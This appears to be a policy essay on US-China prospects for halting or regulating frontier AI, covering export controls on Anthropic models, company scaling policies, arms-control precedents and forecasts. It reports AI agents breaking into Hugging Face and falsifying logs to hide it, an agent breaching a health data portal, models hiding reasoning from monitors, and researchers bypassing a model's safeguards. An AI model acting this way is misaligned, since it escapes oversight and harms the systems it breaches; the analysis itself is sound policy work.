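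Safety practice in China is uneven. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results alongside any release in the past year. Concordia also found that the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Chinese officials fear that safety could become another American excuse for containing China. Parallel rules avoid part of that problem, since Beijing would be enforcing rules it wrote itself.

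The American order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers the fewest dangers. It directs agencies to measure models' cyberattack capabilities with a classified test. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can offer the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing and sets no test for biological weapons or loss of control.

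The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but kept it secret. Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished on 13 October. This undermines the second half of Sheehan's case, because tests can't reassure Chinese officials who haven't seen their terms.

State laws may not last either. Trump has asked Congress to override them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Anthropic asked Congress not to do this unless it first passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, with independent safety tests for the most powerful models. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would remove the only binding US duty to report incidents among the rules in the table. The United States would then have less information to share through the planned US-China incident channel.

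### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the June order, the American government showed that it could do far more than make requests. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities.

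On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing either model to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening.

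The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the export controls were necessary. An official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Anthropic had been unwilling to address the government's concerns. Another official told Politico that the government had begged the company for hours to cooperate. Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. It also said that in the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a weakness, every other model it tested could do the same. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

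Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

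OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The government approved a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as voluntary.

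The episode is good evidence for parallel rules against misuse. An administration that campaigned against AI regulation took its own leading company's newest models off the market, without asking what China would do. The withdrawal also seems to have done little harm to the American position, although RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could hand Chinese rivals a victory. It lasted 19 days, while the American lead is perhaps four to nine months, and Anthropic could keep working on its next model throughout. The loss of foreign customers may last longer, since they now know that an American model can be withdrawn within hours.

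But the government stopped access to finished models, which is much easier than stopping development. The order didn't require Anthropic to stop training or delete anything. It worked quickly because users reached the models through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The order also didn't cover other models that could perform the same task, at least one of which was Chinese.

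The legal basis is also weak. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government never published its order. The government also gave no public test for what makes a model too dangerous. Export controls usually target particular uses, such as making a weapon. The Atlantic Council article recommends that Congress require a written finding of broad, continuing harm before any such order. Congressional committees would receive it within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. These requirements would make the power more predictable and harder to use against a company the president dislikes. When the order came, the Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply-chain risk in March.

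The same administration reasoned in the opposite way about slowing frontier AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". As the models predict, the government restrained its companies without waiting for China when it feared hackers, but refused to do so when it feared losing the race.

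### What the companies promise

Companies face the same choice among themselves. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment unilaterally if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. An executive explained that it made little sense to bind one company while competitors rushed ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation.

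The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

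The difference is clearest for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will treat a model as having reached that threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic says every developer at that point should make a strong argument that even a major state couldn't steal its models, that no insider could cause a catastrophe with them, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic itself promises security research, records of all important development work, and published risk reports that outsiders review, but it doesn't promise to stop if the argument fails.

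Anthropic also aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. It previously promised to pause whatever its rivals did, and now promises to pause if it is confident that they will too, as in the stag hunt model. The new promise may more accurately reflect what a company would do under pressure, but it doesn't protect the public until the others join. Common rules would also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage, since companies under a credible regime would not need to assume that their rivals would exploit it.

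GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Some laws are weaker than they look because they hold a company to a framework it wrote itself, and the company can loosen the rule by rewriting the framework.

On 4 June Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research and society could catch up, but warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). It also said that slowing down "would likely be a good thing", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

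### Calls to slow down from inside OpenAI

The strongest statement from OpenAI came on 6 September, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

Much of Pachocki's concern is about monitoring. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out as they work, and it avoids training that reasoning directly so that the models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. He reports that this check is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

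Pachocki sees one strong argument for continuing quickly: defenders will need powerful, aligned AI against hackers, rogue agents and engineered diseases. He wants to combine safety research with coordinated slowdowns. OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he thinks broader measures are necessary, including safety requirements that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He does not say at what capability or date OpenAI would stop.

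OpenAI has already paused parts of its frontier development once, according to Axios, after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in the summer. It held back after its own accident without waiting for its rivals, much as the table of dangers would suggest. But the pause was partial, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, OpenAI also reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

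Two days later Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced that he was leaving rather than contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%. Companies' lobbying doesn't always match their employees' warnings. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

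### The race inside one country

Coxon's complaint was about two American companies, and Thorbecke likewise thinks that Silicon Valley companies face the fiercest pressure from each other. A national rule can remove that pressure without China's help. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with maximum enmity and µ = 1, four competing teams face a 75% chance of disaster. If a common rule made three American companies act as one team against a single Chinese rival, the chance would fall to 50%. Real companies differ too much for these figures to be forecasts, but a common rule would plausibly lower the risk. The American government could inspect all three companies under its own law.

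Such a rule could also slow the frontier for a while. If the American lead is about seven months, a law that slowed development by three months would still leave the United States ahead. The companies' main reason for refusing to stop alone would then no longer apply to their American rivals. It would still apply to China, and a longer stop, such as the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would use up the whole lead. To stop for longer than the lead, the government, like Anthropic, would have to be confident that Chinese developers had also stopped, which would take the same inspections as a negotiated halt.

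## What evidence would settle the question

The absence of a negotiated halt between the United States and China doesn't settle whether one is possible. Some people conclude that it is impossible, and others reply that nobody has tried, but years without an agreement would be common in either case. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a halt is impossible, and that if it is possible, the chance of agreement is 3% a year. One year without an agreement should raise their estimate that it is impossible to only about 51%, and ten such years should raise it to about 58%.

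A serious attempt that failed would be more informative. If serious negotiations succeed one time in three when an agreement is possible, one failure would raise the estimate that no agreement is possible to 60%, and two would raise it to 69%. An attempt is serious only if both sides want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the two sides must be open to an agreement before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it.

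### How often rivals have limited their weapons

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms control is rare because of the risks of inspection. They tested this view on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers. Together these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

The Iraqi case shows how easily governments can misread a refusal. Iraq had ended its banned weapons programmes but still obstructed inspectors, because it feared that what they learned would help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. The fear was reasonable, since the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war. If China or the United States refused to let inspectors into its data centres,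 the refusal alone would not show that it planned to cheat.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. Since 1945, only two major agreements on other weapons have had such requirements: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that is no longer in use. These counts can't give a success rate because nobody has a full list of the agreements that states could have made.

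Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, come closer to one. They studied 29 episodes involving 24 technologies, and sorted them by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and economies use the technology:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970; agreements on both | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft; many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
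| **Military use hard to recognise** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology; agreements on 3 | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons and drones; 1 agreement, on biological weapons, with major verification problems |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the same category as cyber weapons and drones, and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". Military AI will probably look like civilian AI, and an inspector who could tell them apart would learn too much about everything else that uses it. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead, since others can observe the effects. But other states could then respond only after the damage was done, which would be too late if a superintelligence had already escaped.

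Coe and Vaynman's argument is strongest against limits on military AI alone. Inspectors enforcing a ban on all large training runs would not have to separate military work from civilian work. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the years between the world wars, when the powers could not limit armoured forces because civilian factories could switch to making armoured vehicles. A ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check, but would have done too much harm to the civilian economy. MIRI's draft would limit AI despite this kind of harm. Its inspectors would still have to distinguish training from ordinary use inside a data centre, and might still see commercial secrets.

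### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up a technology that only it possessed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how an American committee proposed in March that a United Nations authority control the world's uranium and carry out all nuclear work with military uses. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the UN. His plan would have removed the Security Council veto over punishments and begun with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage.

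Under the American plan, the Soviet Union stood to lose more at the start, because it would have revealed its uranium supplies before getting anything in return. It responded within days with its own plan, which would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. The negotiations had failed by December, when the Soviet Union and Poland abstained from the UN commission's vote on the American plan.

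Zaidi and Dafoe consider the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. The monopoly ended in August 1949 with the first Soviet test, which the forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* says effectively ended the chance of creating a central atomic authority. The plan also depended on controlling uranium mines. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, explains that this seemed workable because people thought the ore was rare, but by the 1950s they had found much more of it.

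Advanced AI chips are now similarly scarce, and their supply could also spread. An AI agreement would face the same sequencing problem. If it began with a declaration of all chips, China would have to reveal its smuggled ones before the United States gave up anything.

In other respects the comparison is weaker. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies develop AI, that it already has great economic value, and that its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city. A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons gains little from more of them, whereas AI's strategic value has no obvious limit. These differences make an AI agreement harder, but today's great powers know more about each other and neither has a monopoly, which may make it easier. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single case, so they use it mainly to study how officials formed their beliefs and plans, and rely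 less on the outcome.

### The missile treaties

The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 because the United States wanted inspections and the Soviet Union refused them. Eight years later they limited missiles without inspections in SALT I, the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the rockets, since military missiles had moved into silos while civilian rockets had grown larger and still used well-known launch sites. Either way, each side could now check the other from orbit. The two countries were also roughly equal by then, so neither had to accept inferiority.

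The agreements still took more than five years. The United States proposed talks in December 1966, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*. The talks were about to begin in 1968 when the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia postponed them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*. They began in November 1969 and produced the agreements in May 1972. One limited missile defences and the other capped missile forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

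A later treaty is more encouraging. From 1980 to 1983 the superpowers discussed banning intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to escape detection by satellites. The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later decided it could not accept them itself. When talks resumed in 1985, it proposed inspecting only one production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987, after better inspection equipment had reopened an option both had considered too dangerous.

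Equipment that reported only whether a computation broke an agreed rule could help verify compliance with an AI treaty, as was done for missile treaties. But models would be harder to track than missiles, because a missile has to leave a factory, while anyone who has a model can copy it. Unlike MIRI's draft agreement, the missile treaties also left most research alone.

Such treaties also lapse unless governments maintain them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that the two countries were not actively negotiating new limits, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cited reports that they had agreed to keep talking. A halt on AI might have to survive several periods in which governments lose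 interest.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how an agreement can grow beyond its first members. Governments adopted it two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and it took effect in 1989. Gan cites it as a treaty that nearly every country joined and whose terms the parties could check. Members report how much of the ozone-depleting chemicals they make and trade, and they restrict trade with countries outside the treaty. The companies that made the chemicals stood to lose, but they could sell substitutes. Poorer countries received extra time and money to change over.

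MIRI's draft agreement copies part of the Montreal Protocol by denying AI chips to countries that stay out. But no country could threaten another's survival with refrigerants, so a secret producer would have gained little. The substitutes also did almost the same job, whereas a government that wants superintelligence for military dominance has no harmless replacement for it. The protocol is therefore better evidence that trade restrictions can bring more countries into a treaty than that rivals will give up a strategic technology.

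### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

Two of the game models imply different effects from accidents. Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race unless governments then changed developers' incentives, while Roussel and colleagues argue that growing fear of losing control makes a halt more attractive.

The July 2026 break-in is a possible test. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models got into the Hugging Face platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Over the next few months, OpenAI paused part of its frontier development but still released a new model, and its chief scientist called for coordinated slowdowns. Trump refused to slow down, though he and Xi agreed on the incident channel. Sanders and Casar introduced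 their bill to ban superintelligence. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Neither government slowed AI development, which is what Tan would expect. But this is weak evidence for Tan's view, partly because the accident was so small. Tan's examples of a warning shot include a power failure that cuts off hospitals and the release of an engineered disease, whereas nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.

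In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing between equal states can stay stable until the perceived harm from losing control is nearly nine times the value of a safe win. A break-in that raised the perceived harm from two to four times that value would make a mutual pause easier to reach, but both states could go on racing. Either model would lead us to expect the lack of a halt five months later.

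Other causes can explain much of the activity. Trump and Xi agreed to hold the AI dialogue in May, two months before the break-in. In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of a pause, and the US government forced the withdrawal of the company's newest models. The break-in is a more plausible cause of the incident channel, since Triolo expects the channel to cover unauthorised access by AI agents. But governments were already discussing AI, and VOA does not claim that the break-in caused the agreement.

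Roussel and colleagues offer older evidence of rising concern. They cite a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll the same year in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. They also cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to share safety test results with the government. But the laboratories didn't pause, and Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. Opinion may have kept moving towards caution while policy moved the other way.

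California's lawsuit is closer to what Tan thinks could work, because it might make an accident expensive for the company responsible. In the earlier example from Tan's model, developers deploy AGI once it is worth 12.5, but a penalty of 20 for an unsafe system would raise that threshold to 17.5. Unlike the advance deposit Tan proposes, a lawsuit comes afterwards and may fail. It would also leave Chinese developers' incentives unchanged.

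An offer by one state to stop if the other does would distinguish the two explanations better than the lack of a halt does. If states are in a stag hunt and becoming more afraid, one of them should eventually make such an offer and propose a way to check compliance. If they are in Tan's race, each will assume the other will advance and make no such offer. Bessent's statement that China won't pause is a prediction about China, and doesn't show what the United States would do if China paused.

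### What forecasts can add

A forecast helps settle the dispute only if it has a date and wording precise enough for events to prove it right or wrong. The AI Futures Project gives estimates of the chance of Plan A or something like it but no date, and readers might disagree about whether a treaty without inspections counts as something like it. Chan expresses doubts about an AI arms control treaty but gives no number or date.

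Forecasts of superintelligence are also hard to check. The AI Futures Project's range of one to ten years, for example, comes without a probability or a test for whether superintelligence has arrived. A better question would name the fields in which AI must outperform the best humans, who will judge, and the deadline. For an international deal on AI, a usable question might be "Will the United States and China both accept, by 31 December 2028, a limit on AI training that each can verify by inspections on the other's territory?"

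The two forecasts have to be read together because an agreement matters only if it comes before superintelligence. Suppose there is an even chance of superintelligence within five years, and the chance of its arrival stays constant over time. If an agreement has a 10% chance of coming first, the chance of reaching one is only about 1.5% a year. If the even chance came at 15 years instead, the same 1.5% a year would give the agreement a 25% chance of coming first. People who agree about the prospects for diplomacy can therefore disagree about whether a halt is still an option because they expect superintelligence at different times.

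Under the five-year assumption, if an agreement proposed today takes as long to sign as SALT I did, there is about a 47% chance that it will be signed before superintelligence arrives. If it takes two years, like the second round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, the chance is about 76%. These figures assume that the talks succeed, and inspectors would need more time after signing to start work. The START treaty, signed in 1991, took three years to enter into force, according to TRT World's *As New START treaty expires*.

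### Observations that would decide each option

| Option | Evidence that it is closed | Evidence that it is open | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated halt | A large secret training run comes to light only when its model appears | Each country inspects a data centre in the other, or one pauses and the other follows | Neither government has announced an inspection or a pause |
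| National lead | The lead disappears, or it grows and the United States still won't slow down | The United States uses part of its lead for safety | A lead of perhaps four to nine months, and no slowdown |
| Deterrence | Developers move frontier training to hidden or scattered sites | Both governments state the same red line | Large data centres remain exposed, with no shared red line |
| US-China talks | The dialogue lapses, as it did after Geneva | Officials use the incident channel | One confirmed meeting, and no sign that the channel works |
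| International bodies and coalitions | China makes advanced chips in quantity without foreign machines | Chip-making countries attach a safety condition to their sales | Neither has happened, and American pressure discourages a coalition |
| National rules | Congress cancels state AI laws without replacing them | A government delays a model for fear of losing control, whatever its rival does | The United States has done this over misuse, but not over loss of control |

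None of these observations is perfect evidence. Governments can change their minds, so evidence that a government is unwilling counts for less than evidence that the means of checking no longer exist.

#### A trial inspection

A trial inspection would be the cheapest useful experiment. Each country could open one data centre to the other's inspectors, secretly run a few forbidden computations there, and see whether the inspectors noticed. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Inspectors with that chance would catch all of three planted violations only 3% of the time, so catching all three would be strong evidence that their detection rate is higher than 32%.

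Such a trial would test only declared sites, and hidden ones are the harder problem. A failed trial would also be less conclusive than a successful one, since the missile negotiators needed two attempts to find inspections both sides could accept. Amodo's pilot system on a single rack of chips could supply some of the equipment, but it doesn't show whether either government would let the other use that equipment.

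#### A reciprocated pause

If the United States or China paused AI training and the other did the same, that would be direct evidence that both are willing to pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and two years later the three signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. An American president could similarly stop the largest training runs for 30 days and invite China to do the same, which would shorten the American lead by a month at most.

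OpenAI's partial pause in the summer was not an experiment of this kind, because it followed the company's own accident and set no condition that a rival could meet. If the US government paused and China did not, China might be unwilling to pause, or it might doubt that the Americans had really stopped. A trial inspection beforehand would make the result easier to interpret.

#### An undeclared training run

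The discovery of a large secret training run could support either side. It would suggest that a halt could be verified if intelligence agencies or whistleblowers found the run while it was under way, but not if the world learned of it only when the finished model appeared, which would be evidence against verification.

The nearest example is the data centre in Inner Mongolia where American officials believed DeepSeek was using banned chips. They appear to have found it without inspectors, which is mildly encouraging. But DeepSeek had no duty to declare the site to the United States, and a developer evading a treaty would probably hide its site more carefully. One discovery is also little evidence of how many sites remain hidden.

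#### A change in the lead

Epoch AI's estimates of the American lead have ranged from four to 14 months, so a change from seven months to five would be within the usual variation. A lead that stayed above 14 months for a year after the new limits on renting chips take full effect would be a real change. Even then, the limits might not be the cause, because American companies are also making their models harder to copy.

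How the United States used the extra months of lead would be more important evidence. If Qian is right that Washington has no particular lead in mind that would make it feel safe, a wider gap would not produce a slowdown. A president could test this now by naming the lead that would be enough, how it would be measured, and how much time the country would then spend on safety.
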